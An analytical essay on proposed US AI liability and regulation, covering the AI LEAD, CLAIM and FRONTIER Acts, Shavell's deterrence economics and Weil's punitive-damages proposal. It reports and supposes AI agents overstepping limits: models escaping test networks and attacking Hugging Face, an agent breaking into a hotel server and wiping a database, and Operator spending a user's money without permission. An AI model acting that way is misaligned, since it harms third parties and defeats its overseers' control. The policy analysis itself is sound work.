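Warner's AI AGENT Act would regulate agents that shop or manage accounts for consumers. Their providers would have to register with the FTC, protect users' data, avoid conflicts of interest and exercise the care of an ordinarily prudent person. The FTC could remove a provider from the register or seek penalties. Davis Wright Tremaine points out that the bill does not settle who pays when an agent makes an expensive mistake. If a user asks for "a good hotel in New York" and the agent books one that is far more expensive than she expected, the FTC could penalize the provider, but the user might still have to bear the extra cost.

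### The case for acting before anyone is hurt

The best reason for these rules is that some losses cannot be undone. Money cannot bring back the victims of an engineered disease, and a court order cannot recall a model whose weights thousands of people have downloaded. No one can control an open-source model after publication, even if it turns out to give useful help with weapons. Cantwell's plan for separate open-source standards makes sense for that reason, although strict standards could prevent the release of some useful models.

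Regulators can also demand information that victims lack. Because he had the power to investigate, Bonta learned how often OpenAI had lost control of its models. A hospital or a bank would normally have to suffer a loss, identify the model responsible and start a lawsuit before it could ask for such records. The government may understand the records better, too. OpenAI's *a blueprint for a federal framework* argues that federal agencies have classified intelligence, weapons expertise and secure computing facilities that no private company can match.

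Developers already promise to take precautions, but they can weaken or abandon those promises. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored the written commitments of twelve companies. Seven scored zero on the involvement of internal auditors, and the median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer was also zero, though a company may do more than it writes down. Several companies measured their risk against that of competitors, which could lead the whole industry to lower its standards together. OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework allows the company to adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards.

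Two developers might each be willing to spend two extra months on testing if the other did the same, yet both release early because neither trusts the other to wait. A binding rule would let both do the longer testing they say they prefer. In a September letter to Senate leaders, ARI (2026) and a coalition of consumer, family and AI safety groups argued that transparency would keep falling short unless the government set mandatory standards. They also wanted independent evaluation before a company used a model internally.

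That last demand matters because the models that attacked Hugging Face in 2026 were still undergoing tests, so a rule that applied only at release would have come too late. OpenAI was running the kind of test that these proposals would encourage. More testing could therefore create more opportunities for escape unless the law also sets standards for containment. Cantwell's framework expressly covers escapes from test environments.

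### Delay, expertise and industry influence

A three-month review is a long time if a developer replaces its best model every four months. It would delay harmful uses, but also useful ones, including tools that help companies find and repair weaknesses in their own software. Foreign developers could keep publishing models that Americans can download. The burden depends on how many models need a full review. An audit of each major new model would be much easier to defend than a three-month wait for every update. But a series of small updates can add up to a dangerous change, so the law would need a test for when another review is due.

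According to Giella, Senator Van Hollen wants Congress to respond to the pace of change by passing enforceable rules now while it works on a longer-term system. He would also create a joint committee of both chambers. This approach is sensible if the first rules are easy to revise. Otherwise, Congress could spend years defending tests designed for models that nobody uses any more.

Finding people to run the tests may be harder than writing the law. AI companies can pay far more than the government, and a new private auditing industry would probably recruit from the same companies. California is trying to build such an industry. LaCasse reports in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* that Governor Newsom signed two laws under which a state agency will designate independent verification organizations and keep a register of AI auditors. The Institute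 for Security and Technology suggests that government assessors could be faster and more independent than a new auditing industry, since there are only about five frontier laboratories to examine.

Either arrangement leaves room for capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the companies it oversees. Aircraft safety, often held up as the model for AI, is a discouraging example. The Federal Aviation Administration let Boeing employees do much of the certification work on the 737 MAX. Two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people, and an international panel of aviation authorities found that the agency had not known enough about the flight-control software involved to assess it independently. A small AI regulator that relied on developers to explain their own models could make the same mistake.

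Large developers might also welcome rules that burden their rivals. According to LaCasse, OpenAI lobbied Congress in September for mandatory national safety requirements, and its chief of global affairs, Chris Lehane, wrote that it would support global standards even if they slowed progress in AI. OpenAI's support could be sincere, self-interested or both. Whatever the motive, lawmakers can judge the rules by asking whether a new company with a safe model could afford to pass the audit. Londono (2026), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, raises a different concern about Cantwell's plan, arguing that a federal framework would help consumers and industry only if it replaced the state laws.

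### Licensing without a statute

A government that can block a model for safety reasons might block one for political reasons. Critics of pre-release approval gained an example of this in 2026, although Congress had not granted the government power to block models.

In June an executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaimed any licensing requirement. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls, which restrict the transfer of sensitive technology to foreigners, to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. The models were available again on 1 July. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) calls the result a licensing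 system in practice.

In a licensing system, officials examine a product before it goes on sale, and the company cannot sell it without their approval. The voluntary framework provides for the examination. The action against Anthropic showed every other developer that officials could take a product off the market by other means, so a request to delay a release carries an implied threat. The arrangement lacks the protections that a licensing statute would normally give a company, such as published criteria, a deadline and a clear route of appeal.

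This reading is disputable, because the order does not make anyone wait for permission and a single forced withdrawal does not amount to a system. Officials may also have had a serious security reason for acting, but outsiders have little way to judge. LaCasse reports that the White House gave a handful of technology companies high-level details of the framework in August but published no specifics. More than two dozen advocates from the left and right asked for its release, and the nonprofit Protect Democracy sued to obtain it. The administration was still refusing to release it in early November, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026). Because the criteria are secret, outsiders cannot tell whether Commerce held Anthropic and OpenAI to the same standard.

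Both sides can cite the episode. Opponents of a blocking power can point out that an administration willing to stretch export controls could block models more easily under a statute written for that purpose. Supporters can reply that the government blocked two models without such a statute, and that Congress could confine the power by requiring a published standard, written reasons, a short time limit and prompt court review. That reply is persuasive only if the statute also stops the government from using other powers to block models, as the FRONTIER Act tries to do for restrictions based on imminent catastrophic risk. Otherwise, an official who could not meet the new standard might return to export controls. Even a well-drafted limit would depend on judges' willingness to question the government's account of a security threat, which they have often been reluctant to do.

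## Who could sue, and for what, under the proposed private rights of action?

Broader regulation would still depend on officials being willing to enforce it, but a private right of action would let injured people sue whether or not the government acted. The Trump administration favors liability but not new statutes. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, argue that existing liability laws would work better than new rules. Lawyers are less sure. *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports a warning from Gabriel Weil, who teaches law at the University of Houston, that current law might hold nobody responsible when an AI agent does something that would be criminal if a person did it. *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) reports that it is also unsettled whether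 the developer or the user should pay.

Four proposals in Congress would answer at least part of this by statute. None had become law by early December 2026.

| Proposal | Who could sue privately | Who could be liable | What the claimant would have to prove | What she could recover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI LEAD Act | Injured individuals, alone or as a class | Developers, and sometimes the people or companies using the system | A careless design, an inadequate warning, a broken promise or a dangerous defect | Compensation for her losses, and legal fees |
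| TRUMP AMERICA AI Act (draft) | Private plaintiffs harmed by an AI system | Developers, and sometimes users | Negligence, a dangerous defect or a broken promise | Damages, with statutory damages for unauthorized digital replicas |
| CLAIM Act (draft) | Third parties harmed by an AI agent | The agent's developer | That the agent caused the harm, even if the developer took reasonable care | Damages |
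| AI Civil Rights Act | People affected by automated decisions | Developers and users | A violation of the Act, such as discrimination | Damages and court orders |

### The AI LEAD Act

Dick Durbin, an Illinois Democrat, and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025. By June 2026 it had five sponsors, and the Senate had taken no action beyond referring it to the Judiciary Committee, according to BillTrack50.

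The U.S. Senate's *AI LEAD Act* (2025) would apply product liability, the law on dangerous products, to AI. It sets no minimum size for companies or models, and its definition of an AI system covers almost any software that uses algorithms to help make predictions or decisions. A student who releases a small model would count as a developer, as OpenAI would. Anyone who uses or operates a system, even for personal purposes, would count as a "deployer".

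A claimant could win on any of four grounds. For each, she would have to show that her account is more likely true than not and that the defendant's failure caused her harm.

- **Design.** The developer failed to take reasonable care in designing the system. She would normally have to show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk.
- **Warnings.** The developer failed to take reasonable care in giving instructions or warnings about a risk that it knew of or should have foreseen.
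- **Promises.** The developer made a specific promise about the system, and the system did not live up to it.
- **Defect.** The system was defective and unreasonably dangerous when the developer sold or distributed it. The developer is liable even if it took "all possible care".

The bill defines design to include training, testing and any unexpected skills the system develops. A developer therefore couldn't defend itself by arguing that it never meant its model to learn how to hack. A claimant doesn't have to show an alternative design if the actual one was "manifestly unreasonable". The bill doesn't define that term, as Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers* points out.

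The defect ground is a form of strict liability, meaning that claimants would not have to prove the defendant was careless. They would still have to prove a defect, so developers would not be liable for everything their systems do. The bill requires claimants to show an alternative design only when they allege careless design, so they would argue that they don't need one to prove a defect. Judges might require one anyway, since many state courts use that test to decide whether a design is defective.

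The *AI LEAD Act*, as filed in the U.S. Senate, covers physical injury, property damage, financial loss, damaged reputation and emotional distress. It provides for compensation, court orders and legal fees, but no fixed sum per violation. Only the US Attorney General could seek civil penalties. A claimant would have four years to sue from when she discovered, or should have discovered, both the harm and its cause. For a minor, the four years would start at 18, so someone harmed at 14 could generally sue until she was 22.

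The bill has no general rule on what happens when the claimant was also careless. In most states, if a jury finds a claimant 30% responsible for a $100,000 loss, a negligence award falls to $70,000. A federal judge would have to decide whether to reduce awards under the bill in the same way. The bill does say that developers need not warn adults about obvious risks but remain responsible for misuse they could reasonably have foreseen.

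Deployers would be liable as if they were developers when they intentionally misuse a system or change its purpose or function in a way the developer neither authorized nor expected. Carelessness alone would not make them liable under the bill. However, a deployer would also be liable in place of a developer that is insolvent or beyond the court's reach. A dental practice that used a free model from a start-up that later went bankrupt could owe compensation for a defect it had no means of finding. The practice could seek reimbursement but probably wouldn't get it. This seems unfair to small businesses, although the alternative may be to leave the injured person with nothing.

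If the developer and deployer are both at fault, the bill makes each "jointly and severally liable for the portion of harm caused by that person's conduct". The phrase contradicts itself because joint and several liability normally lets a claimant collect the whole sum from either defendant, which protects her if the other can't pay. For example, a developer might cause 70% of a $1 million loss and a bankrupt deployer the rest. The claimant would collect $1 million from the developer under the usual rule, but only $700,000 if the court limited the developer's liability to its portion.

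### Drafts from Blackburn and Trahan

Marsha Blackburn's TRUMP AMERICA AI Act is a discussion draft of nearly 300 pages, released on 18 March 2026. Judging from Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability, Section 230* (2026), its general liability provisions closely resemble the AI LEAD Act's. They cover the same kinds of claim and harm, treat deployers in much the same way, and bar enforcement of contract terms that waive a person's rights.

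Blackburn's draft would also let people claim statutory damages of up to $750,000 for each work that contains an unauthorized copy of their voice or likeness. Two years after enactment, it would repeal Section 230, the 1996 provision that protects websites from liability for what their users post. National Law Review's *The TRUMP AMERICA AI Act* (2026), which described the plan in January, listed a right to sue companies that train AI on personal or copyrighted data without explicit consent. Combining grievances as different as harmful chatbot answers and unlicensed training data in one bill gives many industries a reason to oppose it.

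Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act (Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct Act) is narrower. Trahan, who also sponsors the FRONTIER Act, released the discussion draft on 7 October to deal with harm caused by AI agents, according to Targeted News Service. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) reported that the draft would make it easier for third parties to sue developers. Stanciuc found that it would hold developers responsible even if they had taken reasonable care. It would create a claim against developers, which the FRONTIER Act does not.

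### The AI Civil Rights Act

Senator Ed Markey of Massachusetts and Representative Yvette Clarke of New York, both Democrats, reintroduced the AI Civil Rights Act in 2025. It covers automated decisions about matters such as jobs, housing and credit. It would ban discriminatory systems, require independent assessments of their effects, and let people sue.

A rejected job applicant could argue that the hiring software excluded members of a protected group at a higher rate than other applicants, without justification. Unlike a claimant in a product liability case, she would not have to show that the software was dangerous or that its designers were careless. She might still need the employer's records to prove her claim.

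### Reckless developers and rogue agents

The disclosures about AI hacking in the summer of 2026 also prompted a proposal from Hawley and Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat. On 29 September, Hawley announced a plan to make AI firms liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). Both could also face criminal penalties for hacking. Two days later, Graham's *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (2026) reported that the senators had introduced the bill.

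Accounts of the legal standard differ. Roll Call described it as recklessness, while Stanciuc reported that developers would be liable if they failed to put reasonable limits on their models' hacking skills, which sounds more like negligence. A negligent company overlooks a danger that a careful one would have noticed, whereas a reckless company knows about a serious danger and goes ahead anyway.

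The difference could decide a case like the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI said the staff who handled its July outage had not understood the earlier warning signs. If a court believed that, it might reject a claim of recklessness but could still find that a careful company would have understood the signs.

Either standard would be easier to meet than the one in the main US hacking law, which requires proof of intent. Prosecutors would struggle to show that anyone intended an attack that an agent carried out without instructions.

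### A company that never dealt with the developer

Suppose a travel agency tells an AI agent to find cheaper hotel rooms. The agent discovers a flaw in a small hotel chain's booking server, breaks in to look for unpublished prices, and wipes a database. The chain spends $150,000 on repairs and loses $250,000 in bookings. It has no contract with the travel agency or the agent's developer.

Under the AI LEAD Act, the hotel chain's suit might fail before a court considered the agent. The bill lets "an individual" or "a class of individuals" sue, and the chain is a company. In 2012 the Supreme Court held that "individual" in a statute on torture meant a human being, not an organisation. The AI LEAD Act defines "person" to include companies but does not use that word in its list of who can sue.

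The chain would reply that Congress plainly meant to protect businesses. The bill's section on developers refers to "harm to business or consumer", and its definition of a claimant covers any person. A summary from the Senate Judiciary Committee also says "private actors" could sue. But courts usually give more weight to the operative text than to headings and summaries, so the chain could easily lose. If the sponsors want companies to be able to sue, they should replace "individual" with "person".

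If a court let the chain's case continue, the lack of a contract would not matter, because the bill expressly rules out that defence to a claim about a defect. The bill also covers both the damaged database and the lost bookings. The chain would then have to prove one of the four grounds. It might support a claim of careless design by showing that the developer could have required human approval before the agent ran code on someone else's server, with little burden on honest users. The chain could also argue that an agent prone to breaking into servers during an ordinary price search was defective when the developer released it, however careful the developer had been.

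A broken promise might be easier to prove. If the developer had advertised that its agent never enters a system without permission, the chain could cite the advertisement and the break-in. The bill does not expressly require the claimant to have read or relied on the promise, but a judge might limit the claim to customers who had done so.

The developer would probably blame the travel agency for giving a vague instruction and the chain for leaving its server unpatched. The agency would not be liable under the bill, because a vague instruction is not intentional misuse. The court might reduce the chain's award because of the unpatched server if it applied the usual state rule on shared fault.

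The CLAIM Act would make the chain's case much simpler. The draft is meant to help outside victims of AI agents, and the developer could not win by showing that it had taken reasonable care. The chain would mainly have to prove that the developer's agent caused the damage, and would not need experts to argue about whether a better design existed.

Under strict liability, victims don't have to prove carelessness, but they must still find the right defendant, which could be difficult. When Hugging Face disclosed its breach, it did not know whose models had attacked it, and if nobody had come forward, it would not have known whom to sue. The hotel chain would need server logs that identified the agent, or a court order making the travel agency reveal which agent it had used.

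If the agent had instead escaped from the developer's own test network before release, the AI LEAD Act's defect ground would not fit. It requires a defect "at the time of sale or distribution", and the developer would not yet have sold or distributed anything. The test for an alternative design refers to the same moment. The chain might avoid the problem by arguing that the testing was manifestly unreasonable, but its case would be weaker than if a customer had been using the agent. This gap is serious because the models in the Hugging Face attack were also undergoing internal tests. The sponsors wrote the bill before that attack, with chatbots that harmed teenagers as their main example.

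### How much the claimant must prove

Congress's choice between negligence and strict liability may affect victims more than any other term. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told Axios (*Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*, 2026) that courts are unlikely to impose strict liability on AI makers under current law if they see AI as socially useful. Without strict liability, plaintiffs would have to show that a company was negligent in its testing, release, monitoring or safeguards. At the September hearing, Paul Ohm of Georgetown University urged Congress to adopt strict liability for developers.

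The Future of Life Institute (2026), an advocacy group, makes a similar argument for a model state bill on catastrophic harm. The relevant design and training choices are made inside a few laboratories, it argues, so victims can't see them or prove what they were. The bill would apply the rule that courts already use for unusually dangerous activities such as blasting with explosives.

This argument has some merit, because plaintiffs can ask a court to order a company to hand over records, but they must first file a claim detailed enough to survive an early motion to dismiss. California accuses OpenAI of answering even the attorney general's subpoenas mostly with public material and redacted messages. A hotel chain with one lawyer would probably obtain less. But strict liability would make a developer pay for some harm that no known precaution could have prevented.

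As a compromise on design claims, the AI LEAD Act lets a court infer a defect without proof of exactly what went wrong, if the incident is of a kind that ordinarily results from a defect and wasn't caused solely by something else. This works well for an exploding bottle, since people know that sound bottles don't explode, but it may work less well for a new kind of AI agent, because nobody yet knows what ordinarily makes it fail.

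### Money, lawyers and groups

Under the usual American rule, each side pays its own lawyers, whoever wins. Suppose the hotel chain lost only $60,000 and a lawsuit would cost $150,000. Suing would leave the chain $90,000 poorer even if it recovered the full $60,000. The AI LEAD Act would let it recover reasonable legal costs as well, so it would keep the $60,000. The bill does not provide for developers to recover their fees from claimants who lose.

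Even when winning plaintiffs can recover legal fees, their lawyers risk not being paid if they lose. A lawyer who didn't charge the client and had a 40% chance of winning could expect an average of $60,000 in court-ordered fees for $150,000 of work. Few would take the case unless the likely damages were much larger. Small claims with uncertain prospects might therefore never reach court, even though the statute permits them.

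Statutory damages can make such claims worthwhile. Under Blackburn's draft, a singer who found four videos using a copy of her voice could ask for up to $3 million without proving that she had lost any work. The AI LEAD Act has no equivalent, so a claimant would need to prove her actual loss. That protects developers from awards far larger than the harm, but it also leaves some claimants with almost nothing to recover for real harms, such as an invasion of privacy or a lost chance at a job, that are hard to value in dollars.

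Class actions, in which one case decides the claims of many people, are another way to deal with small losses. If an AI agent wrongly charged 200,000 customers $30 each, no one would sue alone, but a class could claim $6 million. The AI LEAD Act expressly allows classes of individuals, though a judge would still have to decide whether their claims were similar enough. A billing error that affected everyone in the same way would suit a class action better than chatbot advice that differed from user to user.

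### Contracts that send disputes elsewhere

Many companies' terms of service require customers to take disputes to private arbitration, usually as individuals rather than as a group. A statutory right to sue is much less useful to customers who have agreed to such terms. The AI LEAD Act would cancel any term that "waives any right, proscribes any forum or procedure, or unreasonably limits liability" for harm covered by the bill.

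The clause seems to cover arbitration but doesn't mention it by name. Developers would argue that the Federal Arbitration Act still applies, because the Supreme Court expects Congress to be clear when it wants to override that law. In *CompuCredit v. Greenwood* (2012), the Court enforced an arbitration agreement even though the consumer statute prohibited waivers and included a notice to consumers of their right to sue. The AI LEAD Act's reference to a "forum or procedure" is more specific, so claimants would have a better argument. Congress could avoid the dispute by naming arbitration agreements, as it did for sexual harassment cases in 2022. The hotel chain would not be affected, because it never agreed to any terms.

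A developer might also use a contract to shift liability to another business, for example by selling a model to a small software company on condition that it pays for any harm. A second model bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026) would cancel terms that shift a frontier developer's liability in this way. It would also prevent companies from arguing that a model "acted on its own". The AI LEAD Act would bar developers from using contracts with deployers to waive rights or unreasonably limit liability, which may have much the same effect. A large bank with its own lawyers could reasonably object that it should be free to accept some risk in return for a lower price.

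### Warning periods and past harm

Some statutes require a claimant to notify the company and give it time to fix, or "cure", the problem before suing. California's privacy law gives companies 30 days to do so when a claimant seeks statutory damages after certain data breaches. The AI LEAD Act has no cure period.

A chance to cure makes sense for a missing label or an inaccurate notice, which the company can correct before anyone is harmed. It is less useful after an agent has destroyed a database. If fixing the flaw ended the claim, the developer could wait for the first victim to complain, fix the agent, and owe nothing for the damage. Congress could require notice before a suit for an injunction without limiting claims for compensation.

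The AI LEAD Act would also apply to any suit filed after its enactment, even if the conduct and injury occurred earlier, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act*. The four-year time limit would still apply, but a family whose child died after using a chatbot in 2024 might be able to sue under a statute passed in 2027.

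Applying the bill to past injuries would help families who have already suffered, including those whose cases inspired it. But it cannot change how developers acted in the past, and companies can fairly complain that they priced and insured their products under different rules. Congress can usually impose civil liability for past conduct if it says so clearly, though developers would probably challenge the provision. A compromise would apply the new rules on contracts and legal fees to past injuries, but not the new grounds of liability.

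### Suing over a missed report

A right to sue over an injury differs from a right to sue over a missed report or audit. The hotel chain would be suing because an agent wiped its database. If it sued instead over the developer's breach of a duty to report an earlier escape, it might not have suffered any loss.

Neither the FRONTIER Act nor the June draft that preceded it gives the public such a right against developers. Under the June draft, developers that failed to publish safety plans, report incidents or submit to audits would have faced civil penalties and injunctions, according to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026). Blackburn's draft allows private claims for injury, but it enforces participation in federal evaluations by fining advanced developers that refuse at least $1 million a day. The CLAIM Act covers harm caused by agents, not failure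 to produce required documents.

The AI LEAD Act would provide an indirect way to sue over violations of other safety laws. In a claim about careless design or inadequate warnings, a product that didn't comply with a safety statute would count as defective with respect to the risks the statute was meant to reduce. If the FRONTIER Act also became law, a claimant might argue that a model released without a required safety test was automatically defective. A late incident report would be harder to use, because the report is the company's duty and the model itself might comply with every rule. In both cases, the claimant would still have to show that the failure caused the injury.

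The AI Civil Rights Act comes closest to the direct version because it combines duties to assess automated systems with a private right to sue. If a court read that right to cover the assessments as well as the ban on discrimination, a job applicant could sue an employer for not carrying out an assessment.

She would face a constitutional obstacle in federal court. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), a credit company had wrongly flagged thousands of people as possible matches for a government list of terrorists and drug traffickers. The Supreme Court held that people whose reports the company never sent to anyone could not claim damages, because they had suffered no concrete harm. So even if Congress creates a legal duty, a federal court won't award damages to someone who wasn't concretely harmed by the breach.

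The rule allows some suits over public disclosures. In *Federal Election Commission v. Akins* (1998), the Court let voters sue over being denied information that they said a statute required to be public and that would have helped them judge candidates. A hospital that needed a developer's safety plan to choose between two products might make a similar argument if the developer was required to publish the plan but never did. The hospital would have a much weaker case over a confidential incident report, which it had no right to see. Congress could also let people bring such claims in state courts, which the federal rule does not bind, but the AI LEAD Act provides only for suits in federal court.

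## When does the threat of a lawsuit make developers more careful?

Supporters of private lawsuits expect them to prevent harm as well as compensate for it, because a developer that must pay for accidents has a reason to avoid them. Economists' standard model of when this works leads to very different conclusions for a damaged database and an engineered pandemic.

### What a precaution is worth

A precaution is worth taking if it costs less than the harm it can be expected to prevent:

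cost of the precaution < fall in the probability of harm × size of the harm

Suppose a developer could make its AI agent ask for human approval before changing anything on another company's server. The feature would cost $3 million a year and cut the yearly chance of a $500 million accident from 2% to 1%. That would reduce expected losses by $5 million a year, for a net gain to society of $2 million a year.

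A developer that always paid for its accidents would spend $3 million on a safety feature that prevents $5 million in expected harm. The economist Steven Shavell explains why in *Liability for Accidents* (2005). If a company pays for the full harm every time, its own costs match society's, so the level of care that is cheapest for the company is also cheapest for society. But many victims never sue, and some sue and lose. A developer that expects to pay in only 40% of cases would save just $2 million in expected damages by adding the feature, so it has no financial reason to spend the $3 million.

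Courts can correct for this by awarding more than the victim lost. Shavell's rule is to divide the harm by the chance that the company pays. In this example, damages would rise to $1.25 billion, and a 40% chance of paying that much costs the developer the same, on average, as paying $500 million for certain. This is the main economic argument for punitive damages. The argument applies to harms that companies can conceal, but for an accident that everybody can trace, extra damages would make companies too cautious.

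Bigger awards don't make a developer more careful if it can't pay them. If better isolation of a test network costs $10 million a year and cuts the yearly chance of a $50 billion disaster from 0.1% to 0.05%, the expected saving to society is $25 million a year. A developer with $5 billion in assets cannot lose more than $5 billion, so the same precaution saves it only $2.5 million a year. It would need $20 billion in assets to break even.

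| | Human approval for agents | Isolated test network |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly cost | $3 million | $10 million |
| Size of the harm | $500 million | $50 billion |
| Yearly probability | Falls from 2% to 1% | Falls from 0.1% to 0.05% |
| Value to society | $5 million | $25 million |
| Why the developer pays less than the harm | It pays in 40% of cases | It has only $5 billion |
| Value to the developer | $2 million | $2.5 million |

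### Why the liability rule matters

Both calculations assume strict liability. Under negligence, a developer that takes reasonable precautions owes nothing, which can give it a stronger reason to take them. Without the approval feature, a developer would expect to pay $4 million a year in damages (2% × 40% × $500 million). With the feature, it would spend $3 million and owe no damages, so it would add the feature after all. It still wouldn't isolate the network, because the expected damages from not doing so are only $5 million a year, half of what isolation would cost.

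That extra incentive applies only to precautions a court can see. A judge can find out whether an agent asked for approval, but would have a much harder time judging how attentively engineers read their logs, or whether the company should have spent another month looking for a better safety method. Shavell points out that strict liability rewards these less visible efforts too, because anything that prevents accidents reduces the damages the company pays.

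A negligence rule also does not discourage companies from taking a risk too often. Even with the approval feature, the agent causes $5 million a year in expected harm. If its benefits come to only $4 million after all other costs, society would be better off without it, but a careful developer owes nothing for accidents under negligence and will sell it anyway. Strict liability, if it reliably made the developer pay, would keep the agent off the market. The frequency of risk-taking matters for AI because a company can run thousands of copies of an agent at once or repeat a dangerous test every week.

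The threat of a lawsuit does less to make developers careful when customers can judge a product's safety for themselves. A coding assistant that keeps breaking its users' software will lose users even if nobody sues. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, therefore expects liability and insurance to make the most difference where accidents are large and rare and the victims are people who aren't customers.

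### Shavell's four conditions

Even where the threat of a lawsuit does little to make developers careful, a regulator might not do better. *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1983) compares lawsuits and regulation on four factors: who knows more about the risk, whether the company could pay for the harm, whether anyone would sue it, and what each system costs to run.

Liability works well for risks that companies understand better than officials do, because it lets each company choose its own precautions. Developers know far more than the government about how their models work and where they fail. A federal rule on how agents should handle passwords might be out of date within months. But a developer may not know which laboratory step is holding back a terrorist group, and the officials who do know can't publish the answer. The threat of damages also can't make a company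 avoid a danger it hasn't noticed, though it does give the company a reason to look. OpenAI's staff saw warning signs before the Hugging Face attack but did not understand them.

Trout asked in 2025 which AI companies could pay $20 billion, roughly the most commercial insurance a company can buy. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could, because each had net assets in the hundreds of billions. Many start-ups could not, and OpenAI's survival would have depended on its investors putting in more money.

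The leading start-ups have grown much larger since then. Fortune reported in November 2026 that Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter, although the company also had about $895 billion in future spending commitments. A $20 billion judgment might therefore no longer ruin the leading laboratories, but a $1 trillion loss would exceed the net assets Trout found at even the richest companies. In a bankruptcy, accident victims would usually rank behind secured lenders and share what was left with other creditors. At the other extreme, a small team that gives away an open-source model may have almost nothing to lose.

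The threat of a lawsuit is weaker when victims are unlikely to sue or can't prove who harmed them. *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (Haykel 2025) describes how an experimental OpenAI agent called Operator spent $31.43 of a *Washington Post* reporter's money on eggs without his permission in February 2025. Hardly anyone would sue over that amount. Other victims suffer large losses but can't show who caused them. Courts traditionally require a probability above 50% that the defendant caused the harm. If three companies' models are equally likely to have written the code that shut down a factory, each company is only 33% likely to be responsible, so none of them pays.

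Shavell describes an alternative in which each company pays in proportion to the probability that it caused the harm. Each of the three would then pay $30 million of a $90 million loss. Across many such cases, the companies would face the right incentives if courts could estimate the probabilities. That would be hard when a criminal has used several models, a textbook and his own skill. A developer will argue that the criminal would have succeeded without its help, and it may be right.

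**Running costs.** Courts incur costs only after an accident, whereas inspectors have to visit safe companies as well as dangerous ones. This favours liability over inspection for the thousands of businesses that build products on AI models. The argument is weaker at the frontier, where there are only about five laboratories to inspect. If inspecting each one cost $20 million a year, the programme would pay for itself by cutting the yearly chance of a $50 billion disaster by 0.2 percentage points. Lawsuits are also expensive once they start. Shavell notes that each side will spend up to a dollar to move the award by a dollar, even if a more accurate award makes nobody more careful.

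Whichever system Congress chooses, it has to put the duty on the right company. *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026) lists this among the main choices in designing an AI law, along with how certain and severe the penalties should be. The usual economic answer is to hold responsible whoever can prevent the harm most cheaply. According to Trout, scholars increasingly agree that this is the developer, with a range of exceptions. A dental practice, for example, can't retrain a chatbot, but it can stop it from answering questions about drug doses.

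### Punitive damages for near misses

The law professor Gabriel Weil thinks lawsuits could do much more than Shavell's conditions suggest. His *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* starts from the problem in the isolated-network example. He argues that most of the expected harm from AI comes from disasters so large that nobody could compensate the victims. He would make developers pay for that risk earlier, when a smaller accident reveals it.

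In an example with invented numbers, a model has a 1% chance each year of escaping and doing $10 million of damage. It also has a 0.01% chance each year of causing a $1 trillion disaster, which adds $100 million a year to the expected harm. No court could collect most of the $1 trillion after the disaster. But if a court added $10 billion in punitive damages to each small escape, the developer would expect to pay $100 million a year in punitive damages, and it would make financial sense to spend money on preventing the disaster.

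In a comment on his proposal, Weil says punitive damages should apply only to the extent that the best ways of preventing a smaller harm would also reduce a larger risk. A customer misled by an airline's chatbot about a refund would get only ordinary compensation, because fixing that error would do little to reduce a larger risk such as a pandemic.

Weil combines this with two other changes, strict liability and compulsory insurance. His *Your AI Breaks It? You Buy It.* defends strict liability by comparing frontier AI development to blasting with dynamite or keeping a pet tiger. A notice from Harvard College (2026) for a talk he gave in February describes insurance requirements that would rise with a model's potentially dangerous abilities.

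Weil wants this system to be the main way of governing AI. Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung had argued that tort law should mostly fill gaps until Congress passes proper regulation. Weil (2024) replied in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* that liability deals directly with the core problem, which is that developers impose risks on others without paying for them.

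### Objections to relying on damages

The punitive award in the example depends almost entirely on the 0.01% figure. If the true probability of disaster were 0.001%, the right award would be $1 billion, and if it were 0.1%, the award would be $100 billion. A jury would have to choose among these sums with no past disasters to learn from. Jurors would also know that the smaller accident had happened, and that knowledge tends to make a danger look more obvious than it was.

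Hindsight is a problem in ordinary negligence cases too. Shavell shows that if companies can't predict what a court will call careless, they may take excessive precautions to leave a margin for error. A chatbot developer might respond by refusing harmless medical questions. Strict liability avoids most of this problem because the court doesn't have to decide whether the company was careless. The punitive damages Weil proposes bring it back, since the court must estimate what the danger looked like before the accident.

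The Constitution is another obstacle. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court said that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would be lawful. The award in the example is 1,000 times the compensation. A $10 billion award would also bankrupt a developer with $5 billion, so the developer's assets would again cap what it pays, this time for an earlier accident. The victim of a $10 million accident would also receive far more than the harm suffered. Congress could avoid that windfall by sending the extra money to the government as a fine, as Shavell recommends when the right deterrent is larger than the right compensation.

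Weil acknowledges that companies might become very good at preventing the small accidents that lead to lawsuits without doing much about the large ones. For example, a developer could train its agents to stay away from hospitals and banks, which have good lawyers, without removing the agents' tendency to break into systems. The small accidents that serve as warnings would then stop. He proposes making the award depend heavily on how closely the risks of small and large accidents are connected, but that gives the court another quantity it can't easily measure.

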